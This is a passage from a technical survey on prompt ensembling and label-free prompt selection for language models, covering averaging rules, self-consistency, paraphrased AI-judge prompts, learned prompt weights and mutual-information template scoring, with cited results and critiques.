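| Equal-weight average of the top three or five | 36.6 | 40.6 |
| Learned weights | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| At least one template gives the right answer | 52.6 | 56.1 |

On BERT-large, finding a better template accounts for 7.1 of the 11.6 points of improvement. On the smaller BERT-base, it accounts for 3 of the 8.5 points, and the rest came from combining templates. The last row gives the coverage, counted over templates instead of samples. It shows that at least one template often gave the right answer when the average didn't.

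The answers to some of these relations are easy to guess. More than half the people in the native-language set speak French, and always giving each relation's most common answer scores 22%. When Jiang and colleagues weighted each distinct answer equally, the learned ensemble improved BERT-base from 22.8% to 26.6%, less than half the gain in the table.

The learned weights tended to concentrate on one template. For religion, "x who converted to y" had a weight of 0.615, and used alone it was 60 points more accurate than the hand-written "x is affiliated with the y religion". Adding templates beyond the best few often lowered accuracy. Equal-weight averages worked best with two or three mined templates, or with about five paraphrases, which differ less from one another. The weights also transferred between models. BERT-base reached 40.1% accuracy with weights learned on BERT-large, slightly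 more than with its own.

### Arithmetic means, log means and votes

Averaging log probabilities can give a different answer from averaging probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and three prompts give A probabilities of 0.01, 0.8 and 0.8. The arithmetic mean for A is 0.54, so A wins. A also wins a vote by two to one. But log averaging takes the geometric mean of each answer's probabilities, which is 0.19 for A and 0.34 for B, so B wins.

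Under the three prompts, the odds of A against B are 1 to 99, 4 to 1 and 4 to 1. With two answers, log averaging amounts to multiplying these odds and choosing A if the product is above 1. Here the product is 16/99, so B wins. One prompt that gives an answer a probability near zero can therefore outweigh two that give it a high probability. If the first prompt had given A a probability of 0.1, the product would have been 16/9 and A would have won.

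Such a veto is harmful when the prompt that causes it is wrong, but it can also remove a confident error. The calculation below uses the probabilities that Jiang and colleagues list for the DirectX example.

| Template | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| "DirectX is developed by ___" | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| "___ released the DirectX" | 0.17 | below 0.05 |
| "DirectX is created by ___" | 0.11 | 0.10 |
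| Arithmetic mean | 0.13 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

The arithmetic mean selects Intel because one template gave it a high probability. Log averaging selects Microsoft because all three templates gave it a moderate probability, while one gave Intel almost none. A vote also selects Microsoft, by two to one, because it counts each template's top answer equally, regardless of its probability.

Log averaging did better than arithmetic averaging in the experiments on BERT. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the way log averaging penalizes an answer if any template makes it very unlikely. Their templates all asked for a single well-defined fact. If one of the prompts were badly broken, the same penalty could rule out a correct answer, and a vote would be safer.

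### Combining whole answers or single tokens

When the answer is a single token, each prompt gives one distribution over answers, and these can be averaged directly. For a longer answer, one can either combine the probabilities that the prompts give to the complete answer, or combine their next-token probabilities at every step and generate from the result. Most systems combine at every step, because there are too many possible answers to list. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two procedures can favour very different answers.

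Suppose one prompt asks for a favourite physicist and another for a favourite author. Under both, the first token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "Carl" with probability 0.4, and "Carl" is always followed by "Sagan". After "a", the physicist prompt gives "scientist" probability 0.9 and "writer" 0.1, and the author prompt swaps these values. Greedy decoding on the combined next-token probabilities starts with "a", so it must end in an answer that is improbable under one of the prompts. The geometric mean of the whole-answer probabilities is 0.4 for "Carl Sagan" and √(0.54 × 0.06) = 0.18 for both "a scientist" and "a writer", so scoring whole answers selects "Carl Sagan".

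The step-by-step method goes wrong because it rescales the probabilities after every token. After "a", the geometric means of the two continuations are 0.3 each, and they add up to only 0.6 because the prompts disagree. Rescaling raises each to 0.5, so the probabilities no longer reflect that disagreement.

Chan and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They scored 200 completions with both procedures and compared the scores with the model's probabilities under a single prompt about someone who was both. The correlation was 0.96 for the whole-answer scores and 0.09 for the step-by-step scores. The step-by-step scores were too high for completions such as "a great guy."

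Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, approximates the whole-answer combination by generating several partial answers in parallel. At each step, the program extends every partial answer by one token drawn from the combined probabilities, then multiplies each one's weight by the sum that rescaling would have erased, such as the 0.6 after "a". When the weights become too uneven, it replaces low-weight partial answers with copies of high-weight ones. More partial answers give a closer approximation.

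The main experiments combined two prompts with ten partial answers, on 100 questions per test. The product in the table is the geometric mean over whole answers, which is the same rule as log averaging.

| Test and model (accuracy in %) | Two prompts separately | Arithmetic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1 and 35.9 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| Database queries, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 and 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
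| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.1 and 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 and 84.8 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 15.4 and 5.3 | 3.9 | 33.1 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5 and 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 |

The product beat the arithmetic mean in every row, and it beat each prompt alone when the two were about equally good. When one prompt was much better than the other, as with Qwen on GSM8K, the product usually did worse than the better prompt alone, so selecting that prompt would have been more accurate and taken less compute. Phi-4 on GSM8K is an exception, perhaps because both prompts did so badly.

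The comparison puts the arithmetic mean at a disadvantage because it scores the chance that one output drawn at random from the ensemble is right. For an arithmetic mean over whole answers, this chance equals the average accuracy of the prompts, so it cannot exceed the accuracy of the better prompt. This limit does not apply if the ensemble returns its most probable answer. In the three-prompt example, a random draw from the arithmetic mean returns A 54% of the time, while taking the top answer returns it every time. The results therefore provide little evidence about voting, or about averaging and then choosing the top answer.

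Working with whole answers also takes longer. On a test that required structured documents, Llama took 0.3 seconds for an ordinary answer, 1.9 seconds for a step-by-step combination of two prompts, and 4.6 seconds for sequential Monte Carlo with ten partial answers. On word sorting, Phi-4 scored 26.2% with the step-by-step product, the same as with the better prompt alone, and 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo.

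### Rewording compared with resampling

For problems that need reasoning chains, researchers usually choose between voting over several prompts and voting over several samples. In the self-consistency paper, Wang and colleagues compared the two on LaMDA-137B. One prompt ensemble used three hand-written sets of worked examples, and another used a single set in 40 random orders.

| Method (accuracy in %) | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | ARC-challenge |
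|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, greedy decoding | 17.1 | 51.8 | 38.9 | 55.1 |
| Vote over three prompt sets | 18.6 | 57.1 | 42.1 | 57.0 |
| Vote over 40 example orders | 19.2 | 60.9 | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| Vote over 40 sampled chains | 27.7 | 75.7 | 53.3 | 59.8 |

Reordering the examples produced between a fifth and two fifths of the gain from sampling. But the methods differed in more than their source of variety. The ensemble of three prompts had only three votes, far fewer than 40, and both prompt ensembles used greedy decoding, so their answers varied only because the prompts did.

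A further test on PaLM-540B gave each ensemble 40 votes. On GSM8K, voting over 40 different prompts scored 58.9% and voting over 40 example orders scored 59.6%, compared with 56.5% for one greedy chain and 74.4% for 40 sampled chains. Having fewer votes was therefore not the main reason for the gap, leaving the decoding method as the remaining explanation.

A follow-up by Wang, Wei and colleagues, *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022), varied the prompt and the decoding method independently. They varied the prompt either by shuffling the worked examples or by replacing the hand-written reasoning in one example with reasoning written by the model. To get the replacements, they sampled 1,024 chains for each example and kept those that reached the known answer. They combined each kind of prompt variation with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and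 always voted over 40 outputs.

| Method on PaLM-540B (accuracy in %) | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | e-SNLI | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer, greedy | 17.9 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| One reasoning chain, greedy | 56.5 | 86.4 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| Shuffled examples, greedy | 59.6 | 87.6 | 84.2 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| Replaced reasoning, greedy | 58.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| Shuffled examples, sampled | 75.4 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
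| Replaced reasoning, sampled | 73.8 | 90.0 | 88.8 | 78.8 | 81.2 |
| Fixed prompt, sampled (self-consistency) | 74.4 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 79.5 | 78.9 |

OpenBookQA consists of science questions. In e-SNLI and MNLI, the model judges whether one statement follows from another, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing. On all five datasets, sampling raised accuracy more than either change to the prompt, though on e-SNLI replacing the reasoning gained 6.1 points, compared with 7.4 for sampling. When the outputs were sampled, also varying the prompt changed accuracy by about one point or less, except on QQP, where it added about two.

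The self-consistency paper also reports 75.4% and 73.8% for the two combined methods on GSM8K but assigns each score to the opposite method, so one of the papers probably has the labels swapped. Either way, both methods score close to plain self-consistency.

This is probably because both changes to the prompt were mild. Reordering eight examples, or rewriting the reasoning in one of them, may leave most of the greedy chain unchanged, including the step where it goes wrong, while sampling can change the chain at any token. Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling the reasoning is the most important part of such ensembles. Their experiments support this for prompts that differ this little, but did not include voting across different instructions or templates.

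They did run each method separately under three templates on the first round of ANLI, a test similar to e-SNLI. Self-consistency scored 78.5%, 76.6% and 76.9%. Scores varied by about two points between templates, compared with three points for bare answers, so resampling again raised accuracy without removing much of the effect of the wording.

In the same table, a single answer without reasoning beat every ensemble on MNLI, QQP and SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, even though each ensemble generated 40 reasoning chains. Wang and colleagues suspect that these test items, or very similar ones, appeared in the training data, so the model could recall the answers and writing an explanation only made it less accurate.

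### Errors that resampling leaves in place

The WiC test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 65.5% when the examples in its prompt gave only answers. Adding hand-written reasoning to the examples lowered accuracy to 55.5%, not far above guessing. Self-consistency with the same reasoning prompt and forty samples scored 55.6%, recovering almost none of the lost accuracy.

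Replacing the reasoning in one example at a time helped little (57.4% accuracy). Replacing it in every example raised accuracy to 67.6% with sampling and 68.0% with greedy decoding. PaLM-540B showed a smaller version of the same pattern, with 66.9% for self-consistency and 72.1% for fully replaced reasoning under greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues infer that the task needs more varied reasoning. The result also fits the distinction between random error and bias, because the hand-written reasoning seems to have biased most samples toward the same mistakes, and only a different prompt could remove that bias. The model-written reasoning may also simply have been better, and a comparison with the best single replacement prompt would test this.

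The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can introduce a bias of this kind. Suppose that half the time a model picks whichever of four options comes first. The other half of the time, the order has no effect, and the model chooses the right answer with probability 0.55 and each wrong one with probability 0.15. If a wrong option comes first, the model picks it 57.5% of the time and the right one 27.5%, so taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return the wrong option. If each run shuffles the options and the program counts votes by content instead of by letter, every option comes first equally often. The right answer then gets 40% of the votes on average and each wrong answer 20%.

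Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft used this idea in Medprompt, a prompting method introduced in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). For each medical exam question, Medprompt finds similar training questions and adds them to the prompt with reasoning written by GPT-4. It then runs the prompt several times with the answer options in different orders and takes a vote. With this method, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The shuffling and voting step added about two points to the score. Because that step introduced repeated runs and shuffling together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing a preference for certain positions.

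A year later, the Microsoft team tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that o1-preview with a plain prompt beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, and that adding worked examples lowered o1-preview's accuracy. Ensembling was the part of Medprompt that remained most useful, but each run of a reasoning model is expensive, so the team advises weighing the extra accuracy against the price.

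### Rewording the instructions of an AI judge

Developers often use one language model to rate the answers of another, and the rating can depend on how they phrase the request. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each standard judging prompt, then ran all five versions on five models and 12 datasets. For example, the judge had to decide whether a response was "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. Human reviewers confirmed that the paraphrases described the same task.

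They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if judgments agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, at a temperature close to zero, had a kappa of 0.89. Human annotators given the different wordings had a kappa of 0.80. The models' kappa across wordings was 0.24 overall, although the breakdown by model and task averages 0.40. The wording could also change which model ranked first. Among four models ranked on factual questions, GPT-4o came anywhere from first to third and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last.

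Subasic and colleagues combined the five judgments in several ways and computed how well each combination correlated with the public human ratings in three datasets.

| Correlation with human ratings | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common score of the five | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average of the five | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
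| Only where more than half of the five agree | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Averaging beat the standard prompt on all three datasets, while voting did worse than it on two. This makes sense for numerical ratings. If five wordings produce scores of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, voting returns 2 even though most wordings led to a higher score, while averaging returns 3.2.

The rule in the last row has the highest correlations, and Subasic and colleagues recommend it. But it appears to leave out the items on which the wordings disagreed, which are probably harder to rate. On graded scales, a majority of the five judgments agreed for only 59% of items. When Subasic and colleagues used the average for the remaining items, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, which is better than plain averaging on Upheld and slightly worse on the other two.

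They also compared several wordings with one model, several models with one wording, and a mixture of both. Varying only the wording gave the most reliable judgments, though not necessarily the most accurate. Five judgments from one model share its biases, so they may agree more often than judgments from five models without being closer to the truth.

The study also does not separate the effect of rewording from that of repetition. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare five wordings with five samples from one wording, so some of the gain may come from judging each item five times. This is a serious possibility because they measured a kappa of only 0.39 between repeated runs of an unchanged prompt at a temperature of 0.7, about the same as the average across wordings. Ordinary sampling would therefore have produced plenty of disagreement to average out.

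To save money, they trained a small classifier to predict when the first judgment would match the consensus, so that the other four prompts could be skipped. They calculated that this would reduce the number of calls per item from five to 1.99. They assumed that the classifier would skip the other prompts for 69% of all items, but 69% is its success rate on items where the first judgment does match the consensus. On graded scales, only 44% of items are of that kind. The classifier also wrongly skips the other prompts for 15% of the remaining items. With both corrections, the average is about three calls per item, a saving of 40% instead of 60%.

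### Learning which prompts to trust

If correct answers are available for some questions, one can search for good prompts and give the better ones more weight. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ELPO*, combine both steps. Their system asks a language model to write new prompts in several ways, for example by analysing the errors of an existing prompt, by rewriting good prompts or by concentrating on questions that many prompts get wrong. To avoid testing every candidate, it estimates which ones are promising from the scores of similar prompts. It then selects several accurate but dissimilar prompts and takes a weighted vote:

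answer = argmaxₐ Σⱼ wⱼ × 1(prompt j gives a)

The weights add up to 1, and each has a fixed minimum, so no selected prompt drops out. The system chooses the weights to maximise the score on labelled questions, with a penalty for very uneven weights.

The scores below are accuracies for WSC and GSM8K and F1 scores for the other tests. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and is given on a scale of 0 to 100. In WSC, the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In LIAR, it checks political claims. In the navigation test, it decides whether a series of moves leads back to the start, and in ArSarcasm, whether Arabic posts are sarcastic.

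| Test | No vote | Equal-weight vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 63.3 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| Navigation | 84.7 | 85.8 | 91.1 |
| ArSarcasm | 83.3 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| WSC | 91.2 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Equal votes added 0.5 to 3.5 points, and learned weights added a further 1.2 to 6.6. Better candidate prompts mattered more than either. In a separate comparison that started from a simple version of the system, adding more ways to write prompts raised GSM8K accuracy from 76.7% to 90.5%, and adding the ensemble raised it to 96.0%. On LIAR, the same additions raised the score from 42.5 to 65.3 and then to 72.1.

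The gain from the weights may be overstated. In the published algorithm, Zhang and colleagues fit them to a labelled set that they call the test dataset. If the reported scores come from the same questions, the weights were fitted to the test answers and the scores in the last column are too high. Equal votes have no weights to fit, so their smaller gains are the safer estimate. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by learning their weights on facts that did not appear in the test, and their learned weights also beat equal ones, by three points on both sizes of BERT.

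## Choosing a prompt by mutual information

Learned weights require questions with known answers, which can be expensive or impossible to obtain. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (March 2022), Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues at Brigham Young University proposed a way to choose a template without known answers. Their method scores each candidate by the mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers, then keeps the template with the highest score. Schulhoff and colleagues list the method among ensembles, although it normally ends with a single template.

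### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit if both options have probability 0.5, which is the maximum for two answers. The entropy is 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero if they are 1 and 0.

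Mutual information is the average fall in the entropy of one thing when one learns another. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, give the example of a baker who wants to know which cake flavouring the family likes best and asks for ratings. The mutual information is the baker's uncertainty before the ratings minus the average uncertainty after them. With prompts, the uncertain thing is the model's answer Y, and the thing one learns is the input X:

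I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

To estimate this for a template t, one runs it on N inputs, x₁ to x_N, and records the probabilities of the answers each time. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

score(t) = H( (1/N) Σᵢ P(Y | xᵢ, t) ) − (1/N) Σᵢ H( P(Y | xᵢ, t) )

Suppose three templates each ask a yes-or-no question about the same two inputs.

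| Probability of "yes" for the two inputs | Entropy of the average prediction (bits) | Average entropy of the predictions (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Under the first template, the answer depends strongly on the input. Under the second, the model is just as confident, but the input makes no difference. Under the third, the input shifts the answer only slightly.

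The same calculation means something different when the input stays fixed and the template varies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define mutual information between the answer and any added context, which may include the template. If two templates give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one question, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Here it measures how much the wording changes the answer, so a high value is a warning.

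### From templates to scores

Sorensen and colleagues first write a set of templates by hand, making them as different as possible. Some resemble exam papers or answer keys, while others imitate a chat between friends or Python code. They then try each template on a few inputs, without looking at the correct answers, to see whether the model gives most of its probability to tokens that could begin an answer. They rewrite or replace templates that fail this check, such as one that would make "I", "think" or a line break the most likely next token for a yes-or-no question.

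Next, they run every template on a sample of unlabelled inputs and convert the token probabilities into answer probabilities. A program ignores capitals and spaces, adds up the probabilities of tokens that begin the same option, discards all other tokens and rescales the totals to sum to 1. For example, one question is about what an animal in a predicament might choose besides flight, and the options include "fight for life" and "feel pain". The model gives the token "fight" a probability of 0.28 and "Fight" 0.06. After the conversion, "fight for life" has a probability of 0.60, and "feel pain" is second with 0.19.

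The earlier check matters because rescaling can make a template appear to produce confident answers when the model was almost certain to write something else. For example, if "yes" and "no" have probabilities of only 0.009 and 0.001, rescaling turns them into 0.9 and 0.1.

After computing the scores, one uses the best-scoring template to answer the questions. Scoring needs no labels, so one can score the templates on the same questions one wants answered, as was done in these experiments.

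Reading only the first token saves computation, since a single run gives the whole distribution. But a wrong word could count as correct if it begins with the same token as the right one. To check this, Sorensen and colleagues repeated one experiment in which the model fills in a missing word, this time requiring the complete word to match. Accuracy fell by three points on average, and the correlation between score and accuracy rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72. For longer answers, one can multiply the token probabilities.

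The score is harder to compute when the model writes a reasoning chain, because the answer comes at the end and many chains can lead to it. One would have to estimate each answer distribution from repeated samples, and too few samples inflate the score. With one sample per input, every prediction looks certain, so a template that produced "yes" or "no" at random would score about 1 bit. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) also works without labels, using a language model as a judge to compare candidate prompts in pairs.

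### Confidence, balance and correct answers

One argument for the method relies on calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it assigns a probability of 60% are right 60% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which networks were calibrated after about one pass through their training data but lost calibration when they overfitted it. They calculate that GPT-3 made 1.57 passes on average, so they expect it to be fairly well calibrated. They therefore expect a template that produces confident answers to be accurate.

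But calibration is a reason only to choose the most confident template. If a model is calibrated under every template, its average prediction always matches the true share of each answer, so the first term of the score is the same for every template and only confidence affects the ranking. In the example above, a template that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every input can be calibrated only if 90% of the correct answers are "yes", and one that gives an even mix of 0.9 and 0.1 only if half of them are, so the two cannot both be calibrated on the same dataset. The first term is useful because calibration sometimes fails, and it lowers the score of a template that leads to the same answer almost every time.

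Sorensen and colleagues also argue that the score combines two desirable properties, answers that are balanced across the dataset and confident for each input. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) interpret it the same way in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*. But balance is desirable only if the correct answers are fairly balanced too. Suppose 5% of a set of messages are spam. A template that leads the model to label every message correctly and with certainty scores 0.29 bits. A template that leads it to confidently label the longer half of the messages as spam and the rest as not spam scores 1 bit, even though its labels are right only half the time if length is unrelated to spam.

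The third argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal cannot add information to it. Write f(X) for the input after insertion into the template. Then

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The two sides of the bound are equal for every template, so its tightness gives no reason to prefer one. The model receives only the filled-in template, so the original input cannot reveal more about the model's answer than the filled-in template does. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that the template with the highest score gives the tightest lower bound on the right-hand side, and so preserves the most information between input and output. This would be a strong argument if Y were the correct answer, but Y is the model's own answer, so the right-hand side changes with the template too.

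The theorem does have a useful consequence for correct answers. Write C for the correct answer. The model has no access to C except through the input, so

I(C; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The score is thus an upper limit on how much the model's answers reveal about the correct ones. A score near zero means the answers reveal almost nothing. A high score means the answers can be accurate, but does not guarantee that they are.

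Even this limit applies only to answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities, while accuracy usually depends on the most probable answer. If the correct answers in the example are "yes" and "no", the template with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is right both times despite scoring only 0.03 bits.

With film reviews, too, the higher-scoring of two templates was less accurate. With the choice worded as "negative or positive", GPT-3 was 85.2% accurate and the template's score was 0.026 nats. (Sorensen and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.) Reversing the order to "positive or negative" raised the score to 0.042 nats but lowered accuracy to 62.8%.

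### Swapped labels

Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which answers they belong to. If a template gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two inputs whose correct answers are "yes" and "no", it gets both right. Swapping the two labels makes both answers wrong, but the score is still 0.53 bits. For the same reason, a two-answer template that is right 95% of the time has the same mutual information as its label-swapped version, which is right 5% of the time.

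A mistake in matching tokens to labels could cause this. For each template, the method needs a list of which tokens stand for which label. If a template asks "Is this review negative?" but the list maps "yes" to positive, every predicted label is reversed, and the error doesn't affect the score.

The experiments on the largest GPT-3 contain no clear case of swapped labels. On the four datasets with two possible answers, the least accurate templates were right between 44% and 50% of the time, which suggests guessing rather than reversal. On the missing-word task, however, one template had a high score of 3.648 nats but was right only 5.0% of the time, while another scored 3.644 nats and was right 25.6% of the time. With the first template, the model's answer depended strongly on the story but was rarely the missing word.

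A few labelled examples are enough to detect a complete swap. If a template is right 90% of the time, it will get at least three of five random questions right in 99% of cases, while the same template with its answers swapped will do so in only 1%.

A later label-free method also needed an extra constraint. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. This criterion alone allows degenerate solutions, so the method also checks the labels for logical consistency.

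### Results on eight datasets

Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, with 20 templates and 500 random inputs for each. The eight models, all from 2021 or earlier, ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The table gives results for the largest GPT-3 on seven of the datasets. On the eighth, a set of five-option common-sense questions, the template with the highest mutual information was also the most accurate. The averages are calculated from the accuracies of the individual templates.

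| Dataset | Correlation of score and accuracy | Average template (accuracy in %) | Template with the highest score | Oracle prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (one-word answers from a passage) | 0.92 | 65 | 75.4 | 82.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.86 | 52 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| ROCStories (missing word in a story) | 0.68 | 24 | 52.4 | 53.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.71 | 77 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
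| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.70 | 66 | 75.2 | 77.8 |
| COPA (the more plausible cause or effect) | 0.62 | 55 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| WiC (same or different word sense) | 0.33 | 49 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

The oracle prompt is the candidate with the highest measured accuracy, and identifying it requires knowing the correct answers. Selecting by mutual information picked the oracle prompt on three of the eight datasets. Averaged over all eight, the chosen template's accuracy was 90% of the way from the candidates' average to the oracle's. The lowest figure for a single dataset was 62%, on SQuAD.

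WiC counts as a complete success in that average, although the chosen template had only 52% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. With 500 questions, a two-point difference could easily be chance. Leaving WiC out lowers the average only slightly, to 88%.

The success on COPA was partly luck. The chosen template scored 0.044 nats. Without it, the method would have chosen the runner-up, which scored 0.036 but was no better than guessing, at 50.2% accuracy. The third template scored 0.034 and was 76.2% accurate. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this weakness and recommend a diverse set of candidates.

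On SQuAD, much of the strong correlation comes from whether a template included a solved question. Eight of the 20 did, and all eight had higher scores and higher accuracy than any of the other 12. The correlation is still about 0.86 among those 12, but only about 0.2 among the eight. The score could therefore rule out weak templates but ranked the strong ones poorly, which is why the template it selected was almost seven points less accurate than the best. Because the solved questions came with correct answers, those eight templates used a little labelled data, even though the selection used none.

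Scores can mislead when templates use different answer formats. On the common-sense questions, a template that asked for the letter of an option scored 0.083 nats and was 46.6% accurate, while one that asked for the option itself scored 0.376 nats but was 33.6% accurate. There is also no general threshold for a good score. The highest score on BoolQ was 0.090 nats, while most SQuAD templates scored above 3. Sorensen and colleagues advise against using the method on a task without some idea of the score needed for acceptable accuracy.

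Results on smaller models were less consistent. For the three word-prediction tasks, SQuAD, LAMBADA and ROCStories, the correlation was at least 0.59 on every model. For BoolQ and COPA it was sometimes negative, reaching −0.50 and −0.46 on GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. No template did much better than guessing on WiC with any model, or on COPA with any model except the largest GPT-3, so the choice of template could make little difference there. On the other six datasets, the chosen template beat the average in 83% of model-dataset pairs, and in all of them for the two largest models.

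*Knowing How to Edit* (2025) later used mutual information as one of several signals in a classifier trained to predict whether a prompt would be right more than half the time. A mutual-information score accounted for 10.7% of the weight in the classifier's predictions, compared with 30.9% for a measure of the query's entropy.

### When a few labels are available

Someone with a few labelled examples can choose the template with the highest accuracy on them. Sorensen and colleagues compared this method with mutual information, which does not use the labels, on the largest GPT-3, using between two and 256 examples. For each number of examples, they split the 500 inputs at random 100 times, chose a template by each method from the same examples, and measured its accuracy on the rest.

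On all eight datasets, selecting by mutual information gave a better template on average than selecting by accuracy when there were very few examples. Even two unlabelled inputs were enough for mutual information to do much better than a random choice. With more examples, selecting by accuracy often did better.

With two labelled examples, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so many of the 20 templates will tie. Mutual information can still separate them because it uses the model's probabilities, which differ between templates even when the top answers are the same. This advantage shrinks as labels are added, because measured accuracy becomes more precise. For a template that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of measured accuracy is 16 points with eight examples and three points with 256. More unlabelled inputs also make the mutual-information score more precise, but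 they cannot correct cases where a template has a high score and low accuracy.

### Choosing on one model and answering with another

Scoring 20 templates on a large model takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a small model could make the choice. Sorensen and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of a model to choose the template and a model to answer. The table shows the results when the largest GPT-3 gave the answers. The values are averaged over the eight datasets, where 0% corresponds to the average template and 100% to the oracle prompt.

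| Model used to choose the template | Choice by mutual information | Choice by accuracy on labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 76% | 72% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 74% | 41% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 23% | 15% |

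A model with 1.5 billion parameters could therefore be used to choose templates that brought the largest model 69% of the way to the oracle, with a small fraction of the compute. For six of the seven smaller models, templates chosen by mutual information transferred better to the largest GPT-3 than templates chosen by labelled accuracy. A template's accuracy on a small model may depend on that model's particular weaknesses, though the experiment doesn't show whether this is the reason.

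Small models can also benefit from templates chosen using a larger model's scores. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 covered 71% of the distance with templates chosen using the 13-billion-parameter version's scores, compared with only 11% using its own. Only one of the 64 combinations did worse than the average template.

### Combining the top five

If only the template with the highest score is used, a single misleading score can ruin the result, as nearly happened on COPA. Sorensen and colleagues therefore tried an ensemble of the five highest-scoring templates. This keeps the label-free ranking, but errors from one template can be offset by the others, as in ensembles over reworded prompts. The researchers compared this ensemble with one of all 20 templates and with all 15,504 possible ensembles of five.

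On the largest GPT-3, an ensemble of the top five templates did at least as well as an ensemble of all 20 on every dataset but one, with a quarter as many runs per question. The full ensemble gives equal weight to many weak templates. On ROCStories, for example, half of the 20 were right less than 23% of the time. Removing weak templates can improve accuracy more than the variety they add.

Selecting templates reduces the number of runs only for questions outside the sample used to rank them. Ranking requires running all 20 templates on that unlabelled sample, so if it contains every question to be answered, the full ensemble's outputs are already available. If there are 10,000 questions and the ranking uses 500 of them, ranking takes 10,000 runs, and answering the remaining 9,500 questions with the top five templates takes another 47,500. The total is 57,500 runs, compared with 200,000 for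 the full ensemble and 19,500 for a single selected template.

How well the ensemble protects against a misleading score depends on how accurate the other templates in the top five are. On IMDB, all five were between 79% and 92% accurate, so one bad template among them would have done little harm. On COPA, only two of the five were clearly better than guessing.

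## Mutual information compared with other label-free selection rules

Around the time Sorensen and colleagues proposed mutual information, other groups proposed other rules for choosing prompts without labels. Each group tested its rule on different models, datasets and prompts, so the results were hard to compare. Yang and colleagues tested all the rules under the same setup. They also showed that most of the rules use part of the mutual-information formula, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions.

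### Entropy and description length

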